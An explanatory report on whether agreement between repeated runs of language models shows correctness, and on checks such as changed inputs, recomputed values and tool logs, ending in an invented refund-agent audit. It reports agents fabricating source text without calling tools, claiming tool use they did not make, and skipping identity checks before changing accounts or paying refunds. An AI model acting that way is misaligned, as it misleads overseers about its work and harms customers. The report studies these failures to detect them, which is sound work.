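The table shows the science results when the students did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. The last column is approximate because it combines Ding's rounded figures.

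| Model | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Most common answer right, at least 80% agreement | Most common answer right, lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, agreed with itself most often, but 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. It was no more accurate overall than GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions (48% compared with 52%). Because it agreed with itself on most questions, agreement was little help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

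Many of these errors persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the science questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement but at most 30% correct answers. A few of these errors may come from the questions rather than the model, since Ding found some that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the share of science sets with a correct majority answer from 52% to 58%. Average agreement hardly changed, going from 0.80 to 0.79. Someone looking only at the agreement scores would not have noticed that the model was now working through the questions, or that its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time, down from 39%.

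The students had not recorded the exact model versions they used, so Ding repeated part of the test in May 2026 with known versions, asking 48 science questions 20 times each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (0.89 compared with 0.82), and both models were right on 48% of the questions.

#### Shuffling the options

Ding tested how much of this agreement came from the position of the options by running 48 science questions in their original order and in two random orders, 50 times each. If a model chooses an answer for its content, its most common answer should stay the same when the options move. The most common answer was the same in all three orders for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose D too rarely, about 15% of the time, although the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

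Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The models' tendency to avoid D can't easily explain the fall, because it should make them miss about as many right answers in the original order as in a random one. The fall could be partly chance, since there were only 48 questions. The unstable choices are stronger evidence that the models' agreement with themselves often depended on how the question was laid out.

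#### The check on Claude models

Ding also tested three newer models from Anthropic, with only ten runs per question and no control over temperature. On the 48 science questions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged an agreement score of 0.94. It reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rate was 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose agreement correlated with correctness at 0.74.

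Opus was right on 58% of the questions and Sonnet on 63%, a difference of about two questions, which is too small to show which is more accurate. The test does show that models from another company can agree with themselves often and still make many errors, and that the error rate varies greatly between models.

The two companies' models also made some of the same mistakes. When GPT-4.1 and Haiku both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases, compared with about 31% expected from the letters each tended to choose. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet did so in 10 of 14 cases, compared with 38% expected. GPT-4.1 and Opus did so in 6 of 12, which could be chance. Agreement between different companies' models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

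### Wrong answers that never vary

Tan and colleagues studied consistent errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a wrong answer as consistent if 15 answers at temperature 0.5 and one at temperature 0 all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

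If this holds for other models, re-running will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors and 30 of them are consistent, so repeated runs could expose at most 70% of its errors. If a larger model makes 50 errors and the same 30 are consistent, repeated runs could expose at most 40%.

In tests on four models (two from the Qwen2.5 series, one Llama 3 model and one Mistral model), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The low scores are almost inevitable, because answers that all mean the same thing have almost no semantic entropy. The high scores overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Tan and colleagues had removed the errors that semantic entropy can't detect. A tester faces both kinds of error, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the AUROC was lower.

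Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity detected consistent errors better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same type of question. Adding a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer raised the range to 0.81–0.93. The second model helped because consistent errors often differed between models. Other models consistently repeated only 5% to 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors.

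This may be consistent with Ding's finding that models often shared errors, because the two studies measured different things. Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and the models could give any answer. A second model may therefore often expose a consistent error in an open answer, but is less likely to do so when there are only a few tempting options.

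#### Why the wrong answers agree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to examine where agreement on wrong answers comes from. A fixed preference for one wrong answer might be enough to explain it. If a model has an 85% probability of giving the same wrong answer to a question on each run, independent runs will have an agreement score of about 0.85.

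To test this, Zhang and colleagues took each set of 50 answers whose most common answer was wrong. They estimated the model's preferences on that question from the other sets, simulated independent runs with those preferences, and compared agreement in the simulated and real sets. For GPT-4.1 on science questions, their figures imply an average agreement score of about 0.87 in the real sets and 0.79 in the simulated ones. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the wrong options, the score would have been about 0.38.

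Across the GPT-4.1 family, fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers in science and 59% to 78% in mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues ran five open-weight models with one prompt and fixed settings, fixed preferences reproduced practically all of the agreement. The gap in Ding's data may well come from the students' different prompts, which could have changed the preferred answer from set to set. When Zhang and colleagues let the simulated preferences vary between sets, the gap in mathematics disappeared.

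This suggests that repeated runs of one prompt behave much like independent draws from a lopsided distribution. The earlier formula for the number of runs should then work reasonably well, but the tester has to allow for very lopsided preferences. The method can't show where a preference comes from, because a misconception, a default and a favoured position would all look the same.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

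In a long answer, one invented fact can lead to others. If a model falsely writes that a scientist moved to Vienna in 1921, it may then invent a job there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy is worse at detecting these follow-on errors. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search checked their claims.

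Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed other false claims than for the first false claim in a series. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The follow-on errors were nearly four times as common as the first errors. Once the text contains an invented fact, the model has a specific story to continue, so its next claims may vary less.

A drop of about a third weakens the signal but does not remove it, although Chakrabarti describes such detectors as blind to these errors. The comparison also covers only false claims, so we would need the scores of true claims at the same points to know how well semantic entropy separates the two after a first error. The experiment did not cover reasoning, code or answers based on a supplied document.

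Follow-on errors matter when a tester saves the state of a long task and repeats only one step. If the saved text already contains an invented figure, every repetition starts from that figure, and all of them may produce the same result based on it. If the tester reruns the task from the beginning, the model could invent a different figure or look up the right one.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. For a question with one right answer, let pᵢ be the share of runs that give answer i. One standard way to divide the error is

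bias² = (1 − p of the right answer)² + the sum of p² over the wrong answers

variance = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

total error = bias² + variance = 2 × (1 − p of the right answer)

The table applies these formulas to invented sets of ten runs on a question whose right answer is A.

| Answers in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
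| A twice, B eight times | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 20% |
| A twice, B three times, C three times, D twice | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.60 | 46% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

If these shares are the model's true probabilities, the variance is also the probability that two independent runs give different answers, so a tester can estimate the variance without an answer key. Calculating the bias requires one, and a model that answers B every time has bias but no variance.

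The share of error from variance is easy to misread. It describes the kind of error a model makes, not how much it errs or how often its answers change. In the last row, the model is right nine times out of ten and agrees with itself most of the time, but 90% of its small error comes from variance.

### Longer tasks and the "Hot Mess" study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this decomposition to study whether more capable models would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving unpredictably, which would appear as variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 runs of each.

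Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, so their wrong answers were more scattered.

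On the general and scientific knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between some runs. The variance on those questions includes the effect of those changes, so it might be lower if the prompt were identical in every run.

As Qwen3 models got larger, the share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, with a lot of noise. The result for easy questions fits Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models make fewer varying errors while their consistent errors remain.

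If length has the same effect on skipped steps, repeated runs should expose a larger share of failures on long tasks. But a model that attempts every step also has more chances to make a mistake on a long task, so disagreement would become more common whether or not the model followed the procedure. Suppose five runs of a long task disagree 95% of the time when the model guesses and 40% of the time when it follows the procedure. Disagreement would then multiply the odds that the model guessed by only 2.4, compared with 14 in the first invented example, while agreement would multiply them by 0.08 instead of 0.32.

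So on a long task, disagreement between runs may be weak evidence of guessing, while agreement may be fairly strong evidence against it. This assumes that guesses vary more on longer tasks. A model that always takes the same shortcut would still agree with itself. Hägele and colleagues did not measure whether models followed a prescribed procedure.

They also found that combining several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. With o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E. Someone who compares combined answers will therefore see less disagreement, even though the consistent errors remain. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error from variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

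### Objections to the study

The best-known objection is to the word "incoherence", which Hägele and colleagues originally used for the share of error from variance. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that this differs greatly from the ordinary meaning. A model with almost no error could count as highly incoherent if that error came from variance, as in the last row of the table above, while a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent.

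RobertM also argues that the study emphasised the few experiments in which variance accounted for a larger share of the error in larger models. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, that share fell with size on four of five groups of questions. RobertM accepts that the researchers could fairly have reported an effect of task length.

One of the researchers agreed in a reply that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing, especially the blog post, overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model size inconsistent and describe the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding. The new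 name answers the first objection reasonably well, but the paper's abstract still highlights the settings where larger models were more incoherent.

A second LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the comparison of longer and shorter runs of the same question. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could make a plausible case for more. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the question rather than how the model behaves. The revised paper still presents its result as independent of task complexity and doesn't rule this explanation out.

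This objection matters more for theories about AI behaviour than for the re-run test. A tester can use the correlation, whatever its cause, to estimate how often long tasks will produce disagreement. But if the objection is right, limiting the length of a model's reasoning might make its answers agree more without making them better.

A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have the information and still make a bad decision. The post predicts that the first cause accounts for most of the variance in long tasks. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision, then letting the agent ask for more, to see which failures disappear.

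The post offers no data, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the causes. The distinction is still useful for procedures. An agent that forgets a rule halfway through a long task may do so in only some runs, but one that never thinks to check a record may skip the check every time, and re-running the task would then not reveal the omission.

### Useful filter or false confidence

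Ding's results support using agreement to choose which answers to check first, but how much it helps depends on the model. For every 100 science questions, checking GPT-4.1's 23 lower-agreement answers would find about 15 of its 52 errors, compared with about 12 if the 23 answers were chosen at random. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, checking its 41 lower-agreement answers would find about 25 of its 42 errors, compared with about 17 at random.

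Accepting the high-agreement answers without checking them is much riskier. It would let through about 37 errors per 100 questions with GPT-4.1 and 17 with the smaller model. In Mehta's experiment, too, most of Claude's errors came with hardly any variation in its actions.

Agreement is most useful when wrong answers are likely to differ from run to run. This is more likely when the answer is open-ended, such as a number from a wide range, and there is no tempting default. The higher correlations for mathematics in Ding's audit are consistent with this. Agreement is also more useful when the model writes out its reasoning and when its agreement scores are not nearly all close to 1.

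Agreement is more likely to give false confidence on difficult questions with a few plausible options. In Bahuguna's experiment, taking the most common of 64 answers instead of a single answer lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because a few questions improved a lot. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen was right 52.5% of the time and Llama only 28.6%, which was worse than Llama's result on its lowest-agreement questions. Bahuguna could not explain why agreement was such a poor guide to accuracy.

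Comparing models by their consistency is also risky, because a more consistent model is not necessarily safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested whether ten leading models applied concepts the same way when writing an answer and when later evaluating it. In a medical test, the more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to mistakes. However, this kind of consistency differs from agreement between repeated runs, and ten models are a small sample.

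Agreement can save computation even when it is a poor guide to correctness. In a simulation with Ding's data, stopping once the answers agreed used 60% fewer runs with the same error rate. Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model worked less well. The best version was right 36% of the time, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered every question, because the larger model was no better on the questions it received.

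All these error rates count a memorised correct answer as a success, so they don't measure how often a model skips steps but still agrees with itself. If a task has a well-known answer, a plausible default or only a few options, we should expect even a model that skips every step to give the same answer when re-run.

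## Checks that tell a stable guess from an executed procedure

When repeated runs agree, a tester can learn more by changing the task or by looking at something other than the final answer. The same checks help explain disagreement between runs, which may come from a skipped step, a slip or an unclear instruction.

### Changing an input that matters

If a model follows a procedure, changing an input should change the result, often by an amount the tester can calculate in advance. Raising one line of a simple invoice from €40 to €50 should raise the total by €10. A model that repeats a memorised or default total will give the old answer.

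Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), it checks how the outputs for related inputs compare, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either one. For a procedure, the test has four steps:

1. For each step of the procedure, find an input that the step depends on.
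2. Change that input and work out what should happen to the result.
3. Run the original and the changed version several times each, always starting fresh.
4. Compare the actual change with the predicted one.

The tester needs to change each step's input separately because a model may use one input and ignore another. In the earlier contract example, the first page gives a notice period of 30 days and an amendment on page 40 changes it to 60. If the tester changes the amendment to 90 days, a model that relies on the first page will still answer 30. If the tester instead changes the first page to 45 days, the correct answer is still 60, but the same model will answer 45.

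A pass can be much stronger evidence than agreement between runs. In the first section's example with concentrated guesses, agreement between five runs left a 46% probability that the model had guessed. Suppose a guessing model would produce the predicted new value 5% of the time, and a model that follows the procedure 95% of the time. One pass would then lower the probability of guessing to about 4%.

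The new value should be plausible, since a model may correct or ignore one that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tested this by asking open-weight models to turn true, false and fictional data into sentences. The AI judge that agreed best with human ratings scored sentences from false data only 0.05 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5. With another judge, the effect was three to four times as large, so the problem seems mild but hard to measure.

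This test doesn't detect when a model reaches the right result by a different route. Some steps, such as an identity check, don't normally change the result, so the tester has to think about how to test them. For an identity check, the tester can supply the wrong identity and see whether the model refuses. For a six-step procedure, running one changed version per step three times adds 18 runs per case, and someone has to work out the six expected results.

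### Sets of closely related problems

In an earlier paper, *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson applied the same idea to programming. They wrote 60 problems with blanks for numbers or short pieces of text. One asks for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list. They filled in each problem's blanks in 100 ways and gave all 6,000 versions to 22 models, five times at each of two temperature settings. Automatic tests checked the 1.32 million answers.

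They calculated three scores for each problem: the share of all answers that were right, the share of versions the model got right at least once, and the share it got right in all five runs. If a model gets 90 of 100 versions right every time, six some of the time and four never, the second score is 0.96 and the third is 0.90.

The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median accuracy above 95% across the 60 problems, but each did far worse on 9 to 14 of them. Many models solved a problem with some numbers and failed with others. Honarvar and colleagues argue that a model that can truly reason should not fail to add up the even numbers for positions 100 and 200 if it can do so for most other pairs. A single failure could be a slip, but it is much harder to explain failures that way when a model fails one version five times out of five and always gets other versions right.

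The versions that a model never gets right matter most to the re-run test, because the model could give the same wrong answer every time one is repeated. Honarvar and colleagues concentrated on consistent success instead. They also asked two programmers to solve one version of every problem, and as a result reworded ten questions and corrected ten of the automatic tests. This supports the earlier advice to have two people try a procedure before any model runs it.

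The first version of this work, published in 2025, covered five models. The expanded version covered 22, all of which are now old. The design is still in use, and *Humanity's First Exam* also scores models on families of related questions.

### Changing something that should not matter

A tester can also make a change that should leave the result alone, such as reordering the lines of an invoice or rewording a request. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies this to systems that process documents, where a different file format should not change the substance of the output. The test catches answers that depend on position or phrasing. Ding caught such answers by shuffling multiple-choice options. A model that ignores its input and always returns the same default will also pass, so testers also need a test in which the result should change.

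Changing the input and comparing the outputs can raise false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 kinds of change. It warns that a paraphrase or misspelling can accidentally alter the meaning, and that two different outputs may both be acceptable. Someone should read the reworded inputs before using them.

Models may also change their answers after almost any edit, which makes it hard to know what caused a particular change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they kept the gender and reworded one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the gender swap result doesn't by itself show that the model is sensitive to gender.

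They therefore recommend comparing the change being tested with a rewording that alters about as much text but shouldn't affect the answer. When they applied this to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The comparison matters a lot when the tester knows only that the answer should change, but less when the procedure predicts an exact new result, since a model that is merely sensitive to changes in the text will rarely produce that result by chance.

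Yang and colleagues also found that comparing answer probabilities detected more than counting changed answers did. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most probable answer is still "yes". A tester who can't see the probabilities can compare how often each answer appears in repeated runs of the two versions.

A tester can try several wordings without adding runs, for example by running five wordings twice each instead of one wording ten times. Differences between two runs of the same wording show ordinary variation, and differences between wordings show that variation plus any effect of the wording. With only two runs per wording, both estimates are rough.

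### Two photos of one meal

Wang and colleagues' meal-photo study, published in *JMIR Diabetes* in 2026, separates these two sources of variation. Half of its 20 pairs of photos differ in camera angle and half in how the dishes are arranged. The formula from the first section, written out for photos A and B, is

expected value of (Y_A − Y_B)² = (μ_A − μ_B)² + variance of Y_A + variance of Y_B

Here Y is a single estimate, and μ is the average the model would give over many requests. The first term on the right is the variation between images, and the other two are the variation within each image. With 60 requests per photo, the researchers could estimate all three terms. They took square roots to return to grams or calories, then divided by the average estimate for the meal to compare nutrients.

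Suppose a model estimates the carbohydrates in two photos of the same meal. Its estimates average 40 g for one photo and 60 g for the other, each with a standard deviation of 2 g. Someone who repeats either photo will see very stable answers, with a typical difference of only 2.8 g between two estimates. But an estimate from one photo typically differs from an estimate from the other by 20.2 g. The meal has only one true carbohydrate content, so at least one of the averages must be wrong by 10 g or more.

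Repeating one photo hides this error because the shadows, angles and hidden food are the same each time, and the model may misjudge them in the same way. A second photo changes those details, so an error that depends on them also changes and becomes visible. An error that is the same in both photos stays hidden, and Claude's estimate of 28 g for the cheese sandwich might well be the same from a new camera angle.

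GPT-4o's average estimates shifted more when the dishes moved than when the camera did, while GPT-5.1's shifted about equally in both cases. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GPT-5.1's larger overall shifts may come from greater sensitivity to small visual differences. Some sensitivity is useful because a new angle can reveal food hidden behind a bowl.

This calculation is less reliable with fewer requests, because the two averages will differ more by chance. If each photo's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 g and the tester makes five requests per photo, the averages will typically differ by about 6 g even if the choice of photo has no effect. With 60 requests per photo, that falls to about 2 g. Wang and colleagues suggest combining estimates from several photos to get a steadier answer. The separate averages are worth recording first, because the combined estimate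 doesn't show the difference between them.

### Recomputing intermediate values

Even a model that responds correctly to every changed input may not have followed the procedure. A sample prompt from Panda and colleagues gives the model two numbers, x and y, and tells it to add them, multiply the sum by y, divide by y, subtract y and multiply by y. If x is 5 and y is 8, the steps give 13, 104, 13, 5 and 40. The first four steps cancel out, so the result is always x times y. A model that uses this shortcut can get the right answer for any x and y without carrying out the steps.

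To check whether the model executed the procedure, the tester asks it to report each intermediate value in a named field. An ordinary program then recomputes each value from the inputs and the model's earlier values, and records the first mismatch. *VeryTrace* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning written in prose. It prompts a language model to classify each step as an assumption, deduction, calculation or conclusion, and to write every calculation as an expression. This conversion can introduce mistakes, so named fields are safer when the tester controls the format.

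Recomputing values catches arithmetic slips and totals that don't follow from their parts. It also helps when runs disagree, because the first field that differs shows where to look. If all runs report the same price but different numbers of days since purchase, the problem is probably in the date rule.

The check can't show that the model used the values it wrote down, since the model may have filled them in to fit an answer it had already chosen. The check also misses steps that produce no value. Asking for the values may prompt the model to do work it would otherwise skip, so if the tester adds the fields only for the audit, the result may not apply to normal use.

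The prompt also has to ask for intermediate steps clearly. Panda and colleagues' prompt asked for all of them but also said that "the output must contain only the tagged answer". They acknowledge this contradiction, which may partly explain why some models showed so few steps. The check requires longer replies and a short program, but no additional runs.

### Reading the tool log

If the procedure requires tools, the log can show directly that a step is missing. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a system at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from electronic component datasheets. While testing models for it, they found that a Qwen model had returned the right values without opening any datasheets and had invented source text to support them.

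The cause was a setting meant to keep the replies in a fixed format. On that server, it forced the reply into the format from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call. Ye and Lin solved this by having the model submit its answer through a tool. They also found that their prompts had been leaking the answers, which may be how the model got the values right. Fixed formats make answers easier to compare, but a tester who enforces one should check that tool calls still work.

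Ye and Lin then wrote two rules for flagging correct answers. One flags an answer if the model never navigated the datasheet, and the other flags it if the model navigated the datasheet but never searched the text or extracted a table. The rules raised no alarms on 207 ordinary correct extractions, but these covered only 25 different values, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11% per value. The rules also caught all 50 planted faults, but this was inevitable because Ye and Lin had created the faults by removing the tools that the rules check for.

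A model can give a wrong answer even when its log contains the right calls. In another 100 runs, Ye and Lin made the tools return either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. Claude and GPT-5.1 answered in only eight runs, all incorrectly. Six of those answers accurately reported the contents of the wrong datasheet and would have passed both rules.

*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) uses stricter tests. It first checks that a required call returned a non-empty result without an error, then that its inputs were valid, and finally that its references were properly bound. For a refund, a tester could check that the inspection report is for the order being refunded.

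The log of tool calls has to come from the program that runs the tools, because a model can write as if it had used a tool when it had not. *ToolFailBench* (2026) reports that a small model, GLM-4-9B, made no tool calls on tasks that required them, although some of its answers named a tool and gave plausible values.

Even a real call may change on its way to the tool. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 commands from real use. Claude Code's command-line tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, special characters or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without an error message 80.7% of the time. For important steps, the tester should compare the agent's request with what the receiving program recorded.

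### Checking traces against written rules

A program can check the log only after the procedure has been turned into rules. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for manuals of up to about 16,600 words. Its rules require or forbid particular calls and can specify their order. For example, one rule requires an agent to check the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to fetch an item.

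GPT-5.4 wrote the rules and, separately, a formal description of what the manual allows. A logic solver then searched for sequences of calls that satisfied one but violated the other, and the system tried to repair any conflict. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 passed this process and a final human review. The low yield suggests that automatically written rules need checking before use.

Anand and colleagues ran the 285 tasks five times with each of six models. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required call that was missing or had the wrong inputs. Like Cao and colleagues' data, these results could show whether answers vary more on tasks where agents skip steps.

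In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, which uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and to judge whether a trace follows them. They tested it on 424 customer-service traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude completed the task perfectly in 58 traces, but AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%).

Many of these violations may be trivial. The most common in Claude's traces was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which accounted for 449 of 723 violations. But AgentPex also found 11 cases in which Claude did a calculation in its reply instead of using the required calculator. In one, it correctly added $248 and $259. Claude would probably have got the same answer each time it repeated that sum, with or without the calculator. More seriously, o4-mini changed customers'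 accounts without verifying their identity in seven cases.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of AgentPex's scores, which covers rules about the content and format of replies, could predict task failure. Its AUROC was 0.68, and at the cut-off they describe, it flagged 48% of the failed traces. The score is a weak predictor of failure, but these figures don't measure how well AgentPex detects violations, because an agent can break a style rule and complete the task, or follow every rule and fail. The evidence on detection is a small manual check in which all 13 flagged violations were real. The true share of false flags could still be as high as 21%, and the check gives little information about violations that AgentPex missed.

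AgentPex also compares the trace with a plan that a language model predicted. In one case, it lowered Claude's score for not looking up two flight bookings again after cancelling them, because the predicted plan included that step. A tester who has a written procedure should use its steps instead. Evaluating one trace took about nine model calls, 139 seconds and $0.019. A program that checks only for required calls costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to use AI judges only for rules that need interpretation, such as whether the agent explained a refusal.

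### Comparing models from different makers

A second model can sometimes expose an error that the first one always repeats. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore combine disagreement within a model with disagreement between models:

- disagreement within the model = 1 − average similarity among its own answers
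- total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of other models
- added disagreement = total disagreement − disagreement within the model

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.98 to each other but only 0.40 to other models' answers, the disagreement within the model is 0.02 and the total disagreement is 0.60. Re-running only that model would therefore miss almost all of the disagreement.

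One experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared ten answers from a single model with two answers from each of the five. Using several models raised the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on a translation task. On short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

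The practical gain was smaller. When the system answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions it was most certain about, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2%, but it fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on a set of questions about common misconceptions. The method worked best when a question had one correct answer and the models tended to have similar knowledge. If several answers are acceptable, models may give different answers that are all correct.

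Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a method that takes less compute because the second model processes the first model's answer without generating its own. They calculate how improbable the second model finds each token of that answer. If the first model's answer is that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gives that year a probability of 2%, the score is 50 (1 divided by 0.02). For a longer answer, the score is a kind of average over its tokens.

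On a broad multiple-choice test, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own tokens. But when Qwen-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.77, lower than the 0.89 for a score from Llama's own probabilities. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that generating more answers can detect errors better, though it takes ten to a hundred times as much computation, or more. Their method also needs the second model's probabilities for a given text, which usually means running an open-weight model.

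Models from different companies can agree on a wrong answer, as Ding's study showed. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. Agreement is even weaker evidence that the models followed the procedure, because both may have skipped the same step. Comparing models from different companies is most useful when there is no tool log and the tester can't predict how a changed input should affect the result.

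### An invented audit of a refund procedure

This invented example shows how the checks fit together. A shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and its procedure has six steps, each with its own tool:

1. Open the order.
2. Check the customer's identity, and refuse the refund if it doesn't match the order.
3. Look up when the customer returned the item, and refuse the refund if this was after more than 30 days.
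4. Read the warehouse's inspection report, and deduct 20% of the price if the item is damaged.
5. Calculate the refund with the calculator.
6. Record the refund or refusal.

Two people work through a few requests and get the same results. To set a baseline, the tester then writes 64 control cases that name the required tool in each step, runs each case five times, and keeps the 60 cases in which the log shows every required call in all five runs. Results differ between runs in two of the 60 (3.3%). At that rate, ordinary slips should produce one or two disagreements in 40 cases, but the true rate could be as high as about 10%, which would produce four.

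The tester runs 40 real cases five times each with the shop's normal instructions, restoring the data before every run. One program compares the recorded results. Another checks the logs for the required calls, in the right sequence and for the right order number. No inspection or calculation is required after a refusal.

| Recorded results | All required calls in every run | A required call missing in at least one run |
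|---|---|---|
| All five match | 27 cases | 6 cases |
| Results differ | 4 cases | 3 cases |

Someone who compared only the results would have flagged seven cases and missed six of the nine with a missing call.

Repeated runs can give the same result even when the agent skips a required call. In case 17, the agent refunds €80 in all five runs but never opens the inspection report. The item is undamaged, so €80 is correct, but the agent didn't base that amount on the report. The tester changes the report to "damaged", which should lower the refund to €64. In five new runs, the agent still refunds €80. Three other cases show the same pattern.

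In a fifth case, the refund does fall when the report changes. The order page includes a copy of the report, so the agent had the information without making the call. The shop has to decide whether that is acceptable. In a sixth case, the agent skips the identity check. The tester replaces the customer's email address with a stranger's, and the agent pays the refund in all five runs.

**Runs can make every required call and still reach different results.** In case 23, three runs refund €60 and two refuse. The customer ordered the item on 1 March, received it on 6 March and returned it on 3 April. That is 33 days after the order but 28 days after delivery, and the procedure doesn't specify which date to count from. In every earlier test case, both dates led to the same result.

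The tester moves the return to 25 March, which is within 30 days on either reading, and all five runs pay. Two other cases behave the same way. The shop rewrites the rule to count from delivery, and the results then match in all three cases with their original dates. In the fourth case, one run had entered the wrong price in the calculator. Five fresh runs agree, so the tester treats the error as a slip.

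In case 31, the item cost €50 and is damaged, so the correct refund is €40. Two runs read the report and refund €40. Three skip the call to open it and refund €50, so taking the most common answer would give the wrong amount. In the other two cases, the results also differ according to whether the agent opened the report.

**Matching results with every required call.** The tester changes the inspection result in each of the remaining 27 cases. One run per case is enough at first, because the tester now has a known answer to compare it with. Two refunds are wrong. The tester repeats these two cases five times each and finds that one error was a slip. In the other, case 8, the agent opens the report every time but never applies the deduction. Its original answer was right only because the item was undamaged.

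| Pattern | Cases | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Results match, calls complete, refund responds correctly to the changed report | 26 | Accept the results |
| Results match, calls complete, agent ignores the report | 1 | Apply the deduction with an ordinary program |
| Results match, call missing | 6 | Block refunds until the identity check and inspection report have come back; allow the copied report only if the shop approves it |
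| Results differ because of the 30-day rule | 3 | Use the rewritten rule and decide these cases again |
| Results differ because of a slip | 1 | Correct the result and take the price directly from the order |
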